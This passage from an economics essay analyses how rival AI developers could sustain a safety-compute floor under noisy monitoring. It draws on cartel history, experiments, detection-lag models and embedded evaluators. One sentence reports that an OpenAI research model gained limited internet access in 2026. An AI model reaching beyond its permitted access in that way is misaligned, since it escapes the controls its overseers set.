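A temporary punishment wastes less than a permanent one, but it also deters less. If the labs race for K periods after an alarm and then return to the floor, the loss from an alarm is multiplied by 1 − δ^K, and the agreement becomes more valuable because it can recover. With δ = 0.9, d = 0.5 and f = 0.05, deterring a breach takes at least six periods of racing. With six, the floor is worth 9.30 per period, compared with 8.76 under permanent punishment. The labs still spend about 23% of their time racing, although neither ever breaches the floor.

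They can also change how suspicious a signal must be to count as an alarm. The table uses the release-date signal and labs with a δ of 0.9. For each alarm threshold, it gives the shortest race that deters a full breach and the average yearly payoff when both labs comply.

| Model must arrive early by more than | False alarms (f) | Breaches detected (d) | Shortest sufficient race | Average payoff |
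|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 16% | 74% | 7 years | 8.29 |
| 3.5 months | 5% | 50% | 6 years | 9.30 |
| 4.3 months | 2.3% | 36% | 8 years | 9.58 |
| 5.3 months | 0.6% | 20% | 25 years | 9.80 |

The most sensitive alarm performs worst. It catches three quarters of breaches, but it gives so many false alarms that the labs race for much of the time. Raising the threshold makes each alarm stronger evidence of a breach, since an alarm at 5.3 months is about 32 times as likely after a breach as without one. In a 1992 passage quoted on the blog yyasuda (2010), the economist David Pearce made the general point that punishing a wider range of alarms more mildly usually wastes more, because it distinguishes good behaviour from bad less well.

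In theory, then, the labs should punish rarely and severely. But the industry may not exist in its present form in five years, so a 25-year race would be effectively permanent, and even six years is a long time. A severe punishment also makes any mistake in estimating f more harmful. If false alarms turned out to be five times as common as the labs had thought, those that had chosen the highest threshold would face a high risk of losing the floor for a generation when no lab had violated it.

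Lowering the floor is another way to reduce the waste. Green and Porter note that a cartel does best to give up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be rarer and shorter. In the earlier model with a variable floor, labs with a δ of 0.5 could sustain the joint best of 2 when they saw everything. With d = 0.5, f = 0.05, and permanent punishment, they can sustain a floor of at most 1.6. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the labs would detect a drop from 1.6 to 1 as easily as one from 2 to 1.

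### The railway cartel

The best-studied test case for this theory is the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. Price cartels were still legal, so it kept records. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railways had switched between collusion and competition, or whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain the prices.

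The cartel had information similar to what AI developers have. The economist Glenn Ellison explained in a 2022 lecture at MIT that Albert Fink, the consultant who ran the cartel, paid workers to count the railway cars leaving Chicago. The counts showed everyone how much grain each railway carried, but nobody could see whether a railway had given a shipper a secret discount. A developer can likewise count its rivals' models and perhaps their data centres, but it can't see how much compute they spend on safety.

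Porter treated the state of the cartel in each week as unknown and estimated it from prices and quantities. Ellison reports that the price averaged about 28 cents per hundred pounds in weeks of cooperation and 16 cents in price wars. A model with two patterns of pricing fitted the data far better than a model with one. At the start of the first price war, the price fell by about half in a week, which a change in costs could hardly explain. Lee and Porter (1984) used a related method and confirmed that the railways reverted to competition and that prices fell significantly when they did.

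*Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) includes a table of the cartel's cooperation by year. On Porter's estimates, the cartel cooperated in 246 of 328 weeks, including every week of 1880 and 1883 but only half of 1881 and 1885. Press reports at the time suggested just 203. For about one week in eight, then, observers disagree about whether the cartel was working, even with the records open.

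These figures show that the railways alternated between high and low prices, but not that suspicious signals triggered the price wars as punishments, as the theory requires. Ellison (1994) tested that and found "some support". He let the chance of a price war depend on the previous week and on signs of possible cheating, such as one railway's unusually large share of traffic. If the cartel was cooperating, it had about a 97% chance of still cooperating a week later, and if it was in a price war, it had about a 7% chance of returning to cooperation the next week. Those rates imply that cooperation lasted about 38 weeks on average and price wars about 14.

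Price wars seemed more likely after one railway gained an unusually large share or after total traffic was unexpectedly high, either of which might mean secret discounts. But the statistical evidence was weak, and the effect was too small to deter cheating. Ellison said in the lecture that a railway that cheated would have gained about 10% in market share while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points, so it should have cheated. He also found signs that some railways cheated.

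Suppose the weekly chance of an alarm were 2.7% without a breach of the safety floor, the rate at which the railways' cooperation broke down, and 5.7% with one. The ratio of the second to the first, d/f, would be about 2.1. With the payoffs in the two-lab example, the labs could not sustain the floor under permanent punishment, however patient they were.

Ellison offers two explanations. Fink may have been too slow to declare price wars, or he may have used a better signal that the data don't capture. There were only 8 to 11 price wars, too few to tell which explanation is right. Mariuzzo and Walsh favour a trigger outside the cartel, because they find that price wars followed unexpected movements in New York grain prices and that unusual market shares did not cause them. This fits Green and Porter's idea that shocks cause punishments even when no one has cheated.

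Other researchers add causes that Green and Porter's model leaves out. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* finds that the railways cut their official rate in winter as the Great Lakes came closer to reopening to cheaper shipping, and that the entry of new firms and unexpected changes in demand also mattered. *The JEC Revisited* calls the cartel "at best partially successful" and attributes this to its members' heavy debts. A cartel of express companies in the same period, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns. If debt was the cause, the railways may have been too impatient to collude steadily, however good their information was.

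Cartel records suggest that information still matters. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein found that members' discount rate and what they could observe both significantly affected the success of the bromine cartel from 1885 to 1914.

### Experiments with noise

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these difficulties because the experimenter sets the amount of noise. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 7/8 chance of another round. In most sessions, the computer reversed each player's choice with a known probability. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one, so they couldn't be sure whether a defection was deliberate.

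In the version most favourable to cooperation, a player could pay 2 points to give the partner 8. Players cooperated in 78% of rounds without errors and 82% when the computer reversed one choice in 16, but only 59% when it reversed one in eight. At that highest error rate, cooperation also varied with the payoffs, from 32% in the version where cooperation was not an equilibrium to between 49% and 61% in the three where it was.

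Players became more lenient when there was noise. Without errors, 42% kept cooperating after a partner's first defection. The share was 77% when one choice in 16 was an error and 66% when one in eight was. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. Players were also more willing to resume cooperation after punishing a partner.

Leniency led to higher scores. At the highest error rate, two players who both meant to cooperate would see at least one accidental defection in 23% of rounds, so grim trigger would end their cooperation after about four rounds of a game that lasted eight on average. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated how each strategy would have scored against the mix that people played. In the most favourable version, grim trigger scored 24.0, only slightly above constant defection at 21.0. "Tit for two tats", which defects only after two defections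 in a row, scored 29.7. A later team successfully replicated the experiment, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

Players in this experiment at least knew whose move had gone wrong. Fudenberg and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette in which players saw only a noisy number that gave no clue to which of them had defected, much like Green and Porter's market price. Those players did use trigger strategies, mostly reacting only to the latest signal. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) kept the payoffs fixed and compared three conditions, in which players saw past actions exactly, through a noisy signal common to both, or through noisy signals that each saw alone. Players sustained cooperation in all three. When there was noise, they used more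 complex and more lenient strategies, which reduced the damage it did.

AI developers would have a harder task than the players, who knew the error rate exactly. Two labs that disagree about how often innocent coincidences happen will also disagree about how many to forgive.

A player can also exploit a lenient strategy such as tit for two tats by defecting every other round, without ever intending two defections in a row. Fudenberg and colleagues found that opening with a defection and then playing tit for two tats would have scored slightly higher than any strategy people used, but hardly anyone tried it. The extra profit was only about 0.2%, and players had 90 minutes to find it. A lab with billions of dollars at stake would search harder for such a strategy. If its rivals forgave any single suspicious quarter, the lab could breach the floor in alternate quarters, so the rivals would do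 better to count alarms over several years than to wait for two in a row.

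## Detection lag and frequency of interaction

Counting alarms over several years makes mistakes rarer, but it also lets a real breach continue longer before anyone responds. The detection lag, L, is the time between the start of a breach and the rivals' response. In the examples so far, a lab that breached the floor and was caught earned T for exactly one period. Treating time as continuous separates the lag from the length of a period and shows how slow detection can be before the floor fails.

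### The longest lag a floor can survive

Let T, C and P now be yearly rates of profit, which labs discount at the yearly rate ρ. Suppose B is certain to discover a breach after L years and then races forever. If A keeps the floor, its future profits are worth C/ρ today. If A breaches, it earns T for L years and P from then on, which is worth

[T(1 − e^(−ρL)) + Pe^(−ρL)]/ρ.

A has no reason to breach if C/ρ is at least this large. Rearranging gives T − C ≤ (T − P)e^(−ρL), so the longest tolerable lag is

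L* = ln[(T − P)/(T − C)]/ρ.

In the example, ln(10/6) is about 0.51, so L* = 0.51/ρ. L* is about 5.1 years at ρ = 0.1, 14 months at ρ = 0.45 and 6 months at ρ = 1. The condition is equivalent to the earlier patience threshold, because e^(−ρL) is the discount factor over one lag and must be at least 0.6.

The forecasts considered earlier give a ρ between 0.20 and 0.77 if the stakes do not grow. Labs that expect ten more years of competition could therefore tolerate a detection lag of about two and a half years, and labs that expect 18 months could tolerate eight months. The limit is also higher when a secret breach earns less. At ρ = 0.45, it would rise from 14 months to 23 if a breach earned 13 a year instead of 16.

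The formula assumes that A loses its whole advantage as soon as B responds. B can match A's speed at once, but it can't instantly make up the research it missed. Suppose each year of undetected breach leaves A with a lead worth an extra 2 a year for the rest of the race, close to the 1.9 estimated earlier for a contest with a prize. After discovery A then earns 6 + 2L, and the condition becomes

6 ≤ (10 − 2L)e^(−ρL).

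At ρ = 0.45 the longest tolerable lag falls from 14 months to 9. At ρ = 0.1 it falls much further, from 5.1 years to 1.5, because a patient lab also values a lasting lead more. After two years without detection, A would earn as much in the race (6 + 4) as it earned under the agreement, so from then on the threat of a race can't deter it, however patient it is.

### Models that rivals cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh analyse a lasting lead of this kind in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms share a risk of disaster whenever the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety. In the version with a lag, a firm keeps each new model internal for a fixed time L before deploying it. The model earns profit, adds to the risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed.

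Both firms start by pacing, which means advancing at g, the speed of safety progress. If one secretly switches to the full speed of 1, the other keeps pacing for L units of time before it sees any sign of the switch. By then the switching firm is ahead by L(1 − g). Both then race at the same speed, so the lead never shrinks.

Their Proposition 4 has three cases, separated by the same two cutoffs as before. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot be sustained, however short the lag. If it is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can be sustained at any lag. If it is between the two cutoffs and the hazard itself never reaches the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium if and only if the lag is no longer than L*, the lag at which racing secretly and pacing have equal value.

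The limit is easy to calculate when the hazard is a constant λ. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit. A secret race is worth

1/a − e^(−aL)(1/a − 1/b), where a = 1.5 + λ and b = 2 + λ.

Here 1/a is the value of racing against a rival that never finds out, and 1/b is the value of racing against one that responds immediately. As the detection lag grows, the value of a breach approaches 1/a.

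| Hazard | Race with an immediate response | Race that the rival never discovers | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |

Higher shared risk allows a longer lag because a firm that races in secret exposes itself to the disaster whether or not its rival finds out. At a hazard of 0.6, racing would be worth 19% more than pacing under perfect secrecy and 4% less if the rival responded immediately, so rivals have to respond quickly to deter it. At 0.9, racing would be worth 4% more under perfect secrecy and 14% less with an immediate response, so even a slow response is enough to deter it. At a hazard of 1, racing would be worth no more than pacing even if nobody ever discovered it.

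If a joint race multiplied profits by 2.7 every year, one unit of time would be a year, and the three limits would be about one, three and seven months. But the hazards would then give a year of racing a 45%, 53% or 59% chance of disaster. If that chance were below 39%, pacing would fail even with almost no lag.

The threat behind these limits is credible. Once a firm discovers a breach in the middle range, racing is its best response whatever else its rival may be hiding, because the growth it would lose by slowing down is worth more than the risk it would avoid. Racing from the start is also an equilibrium at every lag.

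The assumption that a hidden model has no effects is less realistic. A developer can use an unreleased model in its own research, so a hidden lead may grow faster than this calculation assumes, which makes a secret breach more tempting. Unreleased models can also do harm, as OpenAI found in 2026 when a research model gained limited internet access, and that risk makes a breach less tempting.

### Stopping first or waiting for proof

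Pacing starts with both firms already holding back. Racing firms have to decide who slows down first, and slow detection makes that decision harder.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) introduces the problem with remarks made in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors were sure to join, and answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

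In this model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. Only further development is dangerous, so once both have stopped, they safely earn profits from their existing technology. While one continues, both remain at risk, and the firm that stopped also loses business to its rival.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race can't continue past a certain point in any equilibrium. At that point, if one firm stopped, an equally advanced rival would stop too, because the extra profit from going further would no longer justify the risk. Either firm can therefore end the race there by stopping. Competing firms still take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and often further.

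Now suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example has a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard of 1. A firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 from its own progress and shrink at a rate of 0.25 from its rival's. The hazard is high enough that both firms want to stop at once if the other does too. Per unit of current profit, a firm gets

- 10 if both stop now,
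- 1.18 if both race until disaster strikes,
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

If a firm stops first and its rival will stop on hearing the news, the first firm's payoff is between 0.74 and 10. When the news takes less than 15 units of time on average, stopping first is better than racing forever, and every equilibrium ends the race. With a longer average delay, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, although there are also equilibria in which both firms stop. Even when the delay is short, each firm would rather stop second, so both may hold out for a while, but the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as news travels faster.

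The limit is as high as 15 because stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing. But it assumes that each firm is certain the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also allow that a rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it learns. This creates two separate requirements for trust.

A firm that stops first, without knowing what its rival will do, gains if the rival is rational and loses if it isn't. This gamble is more attractive when the rival learns of the stop faster, because a rational rival then responds sooner.

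The firms could instead agree to stop together on a known date. However, each could keep racing past that date and stop only after seeing that the other has stopped. Against a rational rival, stopping on time is worth 10, while waiting for proof is worth 8.1 if news of a stop takes half a unit of time on average and 4.1 if it takes 4 units. Against a rival that never stops, waiting keeps a firm from being left behind. Faster news reduces what a firm loses by waiting when its rival is rational, so the firm needs more trust in its rival before it will stop on time.

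The table gives the probability that a firm must assign to its rival being rational.

| Average delay | To stop together on an agreed date | To stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 12% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 8% |

With delays of 2 or 4, two thresholds divide trust into three zones. Below the lower threshold, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between the thresholds, rational firms may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above the higher threshold, a firm is willing to stop first, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. The chance that they do is at most about 4% if they are 50% confident in each other and the average delay is 2. When the delay falls below about 1.1, stopping together requires more trust than stopping first, and the middle zone disappears.

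Faster detection can therefore make the outcome worse unless it is fast enough. Suppose two firms are each about 8% confident in the other (odds of 0.09). If news takes an average of 4 units of time to arrive, they can stop together. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, each prefers to wait for proof, so the agreement to stop fails and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about 0.56, each firm is willing to stop first.

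The percentages are low because the example assumes such a high hazard. At an average delay of 2, a firm would have to be 38% confident to stop first if the hazard were 0.6, compared with 17% at the table's hazard of 1.

The developer quoted earlier said it would slow down if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner", which means it will wait for proof before it acts. If every leading developer makes the same promise, none will slow down. Better verification would not solve this by itself unless it became fast enough to let one of them slow down first.

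A safety floor differs from this model because developers can abandon it and return to it later. Fudenberg and Koh observe that if firms could resume development, the threat to do so might support an earlier stop but might also sustain a race past the usual limit. They also consider a danger that persists after development ends. In that case, firms respond to how fast the risk is growing rather than how high it is, because firms already living with a severe risk have little future left to protect.

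### Deciding more often

The time between a lab's decisions can differ from the time evidence takes to arrive. The two are the same when each lab sees its rival's last choice perfectly before making its own next choice. Labs with ρ = 0.45 have a discount factor of 0.64 if they decide once a year, 0.89 if they decide every quarter and 0.96 if they decide every month. More frequent decisions make it easier to clear the threshold of 0.6 because a lab gains less from a breach before its rival responds.

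An experiment by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea (2012) supports this. Players had 60 seconds to play a prisoner's dilemma in which each saw the other's choices. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo 2012) reports that their median cooperation rate reached 90% when they could change their choice almost continuously, but was close to zero when they could choose only once. The high rate is striking because everyone knew when the game would end, and backward induction from a known end would rule out cooperation.

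In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) compared three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period between decisions, and a shorter wait before players receive accumulated information. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With imperfect monitoring, where signals are noisy, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make cooperation harder when the interest rate is already small.

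The release-date signal from the discussion of false alarms shows why. Over a year, a breach brought a lab's models forward by 3.5 months, and innocent variation had a standard deviation of about 2.1 months. If both build up steadily, the gain from a breach over a shorter interval shrinks in proportion to the time, but the standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the time. In one month, a breach gains about nine days, while innocent variation has a standard deviation of about 18 days.

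The next table covers the case where labs judge the evidence at each decision and race forever after the first alarm. For each interval, it uses the alarm level at which labs can be most impatient and still keep to the safety floor.

| Labs can change course every | Lead from a breach (months) | Innocent variation (months) | Highest ρ at which the floor holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.18 |
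| 1 year | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.23 |
| 6 months | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 3 months | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.21 |
| 1 month | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 1 week | 0.07 | 0.3 | Below 0.001 |

Six months is the best of these intervals. If labs decide less often, a lab that breaches the floor benefits for too long. If they decide more often, they have so little evidence for each decision that false alarms cancel out the agreement's benefits. Labs with ρ = 0.1 can keep the floor if they decide every quarter but not if they decide every month. Labs with ρ = 0.45 can't keep it at any of these intervals and would need a better signal.

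Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved a much more general result of this kind in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007). They studied two firms that sell identical goods and see only a noisy market price. If information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and the firms can respond quickly enough, they can't collude, even if they can pay each other compensation. Payoffs are highest at an intermediate interval between decisions, as in the table.

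Judging the evidence only once a year doesn't avoid the problem if labs can still move compute whenever they like. If the first eleven months show little sign of a breach, a lab can breach in the twelfth with little fear of an alarm. If the evidence looks suspicious, someone has to do extra safety work to avoid the alarm, and each lab would like the other to do it. Both labs expect this from the start, so they have less reason to comply in the early months. For annual review to help, labs would have to be unable to change course during the year, for instance because they had committed their compute a year ahead.

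The lysine cartel of the 1990s fixed the price of an amino acid used in animal feed. Its members first agreed on a target price and watched the market, but prices fell and they couldn't tell who was responsible. They solved this by having a trade association collect each company's sales every month. A company that had sold more than its share would have to buy lysine from those that had sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that this change removed two conditions of their result, because the new information arrived in batches and was broken down by company.

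Release dates also identify the company, so the impossibility result doesn't fully apply to AI developers. The other labs could in principle penalise the suspected lab instead of returning to a general race. But Sannikov and Skrzypacz find that this helps little if the signals about the two parties are highly correlated. Two labs' release dates might be highly correlated if both labs depended on the same chip supply or published research.

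### Good news and bad news

Some evidence comes as separate events. If labs make decisions frequently, a lab will see at most one such event between decisions, so it matters whether the event is a sign of compliance or of a breach. Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain that in the model of Abreu and colleagues, players who act very frequently can cooperate to a limited extent if the events are signs of a breach, but not at all if they are signs of compliance.

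Safety papers are a "good news" signal, meaning that they arrive more often when a lab keeps the floor. Suppose a lab publishes an average of 12 a year if it keeps the floor and 6 if it breaches it. The probability of a week without a paper is then 79% in the first case and 89% in the second. Such a week is only 1.12 times as likely after a breach, and the example requires a ratio of more than 2.5, so labs that decide every week can't use it to enforce the floor. The count over a whole year is quite informative. The chance of publishing six or fewer papers is 5% for a lab that keeps the floor and 61% for one that breaches it. Labs that decide once a year could treat a count of six or fewer as an alarm if their discount factor were at least 0.75.

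A leaked budget or a researcher who resigns in protest is bad news. Suppose such alarms arrive at a yearly rate of m₀ when both labs keep the floor and m₁ when one breaches it. The first alarm starts a permanent race, so the labs lose C − P a year from then on. While the agreement lasts, discounting and the chance of a false alarm both reduce the value of its future. The loss from an alarm is therefore worth

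(C − P)/(ρ + m₀).

A lab that breaches for a short time dt gains (T − C)dt and raises the chance of this loss by (m₁ − m₀)dt. The breach doesn't pay if

(T − C)(ρ + m₀) ≤ (m₁ − m₀)(C − P).

In the example, m₁ must therefore be at least 1.5ρ + 2.5m₀. At ρ = 0.45 with no false alarms, the minimum is 0.675, so the average time to detection can be as long as 18 months. A fixed lag could be at most 14 months. A random lag can be longer on average because a lab that could be caught at any time has more to fear than one that knows it has 14 months before detection.

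False alarms shorten these times quickly. Detection may take 13 months if there is one false alarm every ten years on average, but only about six months if there is one every two years.

Frequent decisions do no harm here because a leak is strong evidence even over a short interval. The ratio m₁/m₀ is the same for a day as for a year. Labs that can respond within weeks should therefore rely on leaks and similar events, while slow evidence such as publication counts better suits commitments they can revise only once a year.

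### An experiment on speed with noisy prices

Bigoni and colleagues tested whether people do better at an intermediate speed. In an experiment at Tilburg University in 2009, 96 students played a game modelled on Sannikov and Skrzypacz's market. Each of two firms produced either 3 or 4 units. On average, each firm earned 2 points a period if both produced 3 and 0 if both produced 4; if only one produced 4, it earned 4 points and the other earned −1. Players saw the price but not the other firm's output, and random shocks to the price were often larger than the effect of one extra unit.

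In a game run by Bigoni and colleagues, some players could change their output every period, some every two periods and some every three. The researchers adjusted the chance that the game continued so that the expected value of future profits fell at the same rate over time in each version. In theory, players could sustain restricted output only in the version where they could change it every two periods.

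Averaged over the seven games each student played, the results don't show this. Students restricted output in 25% of choices when they could change their choice every period, 25% when they could change it every two periods and 21% when they could change it every three. In the early games, they cooperated most when they could change their choice every period.

As players gained experience, cooperation declined from game to game in the fastest and slowest versions but stayed steady in the middle one, where it also became more profitable. By the last two games, the middle version had the highest rate of cooperation, although its advantage over the fastest was not statistically significant. With four independent groups of players for each version, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

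The harm from frequent decisions therefore seems to depend on players learning how often they punish innocent behaviour. AI developers have no practice games, so a quick response might help them at first, as it seemed to help the beginners. A floor that held for its first year or two under frequent review could weaken after developers experienced a few false alarms.

### How long breaches stay hidden

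A secret lead in capabilities stays hidden at least until the developer releases or describes its new model. Fudenberg and Koh cite a May 2026 report by METR, an independent evaluator, as evidence of a gap between what developers have internally and what they deploy, but don't estimate the gap's length.

OpenAI's Astra gives a rough idea of the detection lag. OpenAI still described the model as upcoming when it announced its first pause on 18 August 2026. By 19 November, ptd reported a capability score for GPT-6 Astra. If both names refer to the same model, outsiders could judge it within about three months of the announcement. The model must have existed in some form before August, so the full lag was longer. The pause may have made the lag unusually long, and one case is weak evidence about other companies.

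If the unit of time in the worked example of Proposition 4 is a year, a three-month detection lag would be short enough to deter a firm from racing in secret only if racing carried at least a 52% chance of disaster within a year. At lower risks, developers would have to learn of one another's internal models sooner, for instance through evaluators who work inside the companies.

A cut in safety effort can stay hidden for much longer, as the history of OpenAI's 20% compute pledge suggests. OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023 to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Days later, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

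About ten months passed between the promise and these reports. No rival had made its own safety work conditional on the pledge, so nobody was waiting to retaliate, but the case shows how long a shortfall in safety compute can remain secret. The news came from departures and anonymous sources, which are bad-news events, and it might have taken longer without the departures. Because the pledge covered four years and set no yearly minimum, a rival in 2024 also couldn't have ruled out that OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute later. A floor measured every quarter would make a shortfall harder to excuse in that way.

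In the two-lab example with ρ = 0.45, the longest tolerable detection lag is 14 months if a breach gives no lasting lead and nine months if it does. A ten-month lag is therefore short enough only in the first case. Labs that expect the race to end within about 18 months could not tolerate a ten-month lag in either case.

Rivals that relied on release dates alone would probably take longer to detect a breach. In the example, a lab that abandons the floor takes a year to build a lead of three and a half months. If its models then stay internal for three months, its rivals see the lead about 15 months after the breach began, and they have only about an even chance of recognising that it came from a breach.

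## Auditors, evaluators and shared information

An evaluator working inside a lab could notice a cut in safety research within weeks, long before an early release revealed it. Early detection helps sustain a safety floor only if the lab's rivals also learn of the cut and believe it. They need to learn of it at the same time, because a lab that acts on evidence nobody else has seen looks as if it broke the agreement first.

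### When only one lab sees the evidence

The earlier examples with false alarms assumed public monitoring. Both labs saw the same alarm, so they returned to racing at the same time and each knew why. Under private monitoring, each lab has only its own evidence about the other.

Suppose a researcher who has left lab B tells lab A that B has gutted its safety team, and A abandons the floor in response. If the story is false, B sees A breach the floor for no apparent reason. B can't tell whether A is punishing something or starting a breach of its own, so it punishes A, and neither lab knows when the other will return to the floor. Such confusion would be common, because if each lab independently gets a false alarm in 5% of periods, B will have seen nothing in 95% of the cases where A gets one.

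Worse, A may have no reason to act on its evidence. Suppose each lab plans to keep the floor until it sees an alarm and then race, and A sees an alarm after the first period. If A believes that B is following the plan, it knows that B kept the floor, so the alarm must be false. If the labs' signals are independent, A also learns nothing from the alarm about what B has seen. A's prospects are therefore unchanged, so if keeping the floor was the better choice before the alarm, A ignores the alarm. But B can work this out and breach the floor without fear of A's response. A public alarm avoids the problem because A expects B to start racing, and racing is then A's best response.

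Theorists have found equilibria that hold under private monitoring without any communication. In many of them, each player is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and so is willing to base its choice on its own evidence. It's hard to imagine companies maintaining that balance when they can only guess at one another's payoffs. Real players may not need it, since the students in the experiment by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette sustained cooperation even when each saw only a private signal. Overlapping signals also help. If both labs read the same newspaper story about B, their monitoring is nearly public.

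### What communication adds

A could tell B what it has heard, which would give both labs a common record to act on. But A may not report honestly. In the two-lab example, an accusation starts a race and cuts A's own profit from 10 to 6, so A would rather keep quiet. A lab that is about to breach the floor is instead tempted to make a false accusation, because that would give it an excuse.

Two 1998 papers dealt with this by making each player's future payoff independent of its own report, so that nobody gains by lying. In Kandori and Matsushima's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, whether a suspect is penalised depends on the other players' reports. Their main result, like other folk theorems, requires sufficiently patient players. It also requires at least three players, and evidence good enough for the rest of the group to tell which of any two suspects deviated. The group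 can then shift profit from the culprit to the others instead of destroying it in a general race.

Compte's *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* has players save up their evidence and reveal it only at intervals. This makes mistakes rarer, but as with annual review, a lab with a clean record could then safely breach near the end of the period. The paper removes that opportunity through its main assumption, that each player's signals are independent of the others' given everyone's actions, so a player can't infer from its own signals how the evidence against it is adding up.

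Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, showed that communication can help even two firms with a fixed degree of patience collude. Each firm sees only its own sales, which vary a great deal. The main assumption is that the firms' sales rise and fall together while both charge the agreed price, but less so if one secretly cuts its price. After each period, the firms announce their sales. Nobody has to verify the announcements, but a mismatch can set off a price war. A firm that has cheated can't easily invent a matching figure, because it no longer knows what its rival is likely to announce. Under these conditions, the firms can collude almost perfectly, and they can't come as close without communication.

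Labs could try something similar by running an agreed set of tests on comparable models and simultaneously announcing how many serious flaws they found. Two labs that ran the tests would tend to report similar numbers, while a lab that skipped them would have to guess. But this depends on the models having similar flaws, and it would reveal more about a lab's testing than about how much compute it uses for safety research.

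### How cartels checked their members

The lysine producers reported their own monthly sales. A company that had sold too much would have to buy from the others, so each was tempted to underreport. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) shows how honest reports can still be an equilibrium. In its model, a firm pays more into the cartel when it reports higher sales, but the cartel is more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. A firm that hides sales therefore pays less but puts its future profits at risk. If these two effects are balanced correctly, the firm does best by reporting honestly.

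The citric acid producers used a similar scheme in the early 1990s and had outside accountants check the figures. Members of such cartels could also compare a report with trade statistics and what customers told them.

Under a safety floor, each lab would be tempted to overstate its safety compute. Other data would again provide some check, because a lab's reported uses must add up to the capacity of its chips, which outsiders can estimate from purchases and electricity demand. But safety compute is harder to define than a tonne of lysine, and a lab can relabel a capability project as safety work without changing any total.

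American sugar refiners relied more on discussion. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, studied notes from the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, which the refiners ran from the late 1920s until the Supreme Court condemned several of its practices in 1936. Members agreed to announce their prices openly and standardised their terms of business, which made discounts harder to hide, but the Institute did not set prices. At the meetings, they decided how the rules applied to new situations and explained in advance any action that others might mistake for cheating. When one refiner accused another, the Institute investigated before anyone retaliated. Some refiners cheated, but the others' retaliation was limited and the arrangement survived.

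A lab that planned to move compute out of safety research for a month, perhaps to deal with an outage, could likewise tell its rivals beforehand. That would prevent some false alarms even if measurement did not improve.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators could do for AI developers what the accountants did for the citric acid producers. ABC News reported that the plan Anthropic announced in September 2026 would give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei called this access "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared it to the way supervisors sometimes work inside banks.

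Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun to receive such access by 15 October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. But the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

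Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch models in training, follow decisions about them and question employees. An evaluator with that access might detect a cut in safety effort within weeks. But rivals would learn of the cut only when the evaluator published its findings, and Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report.

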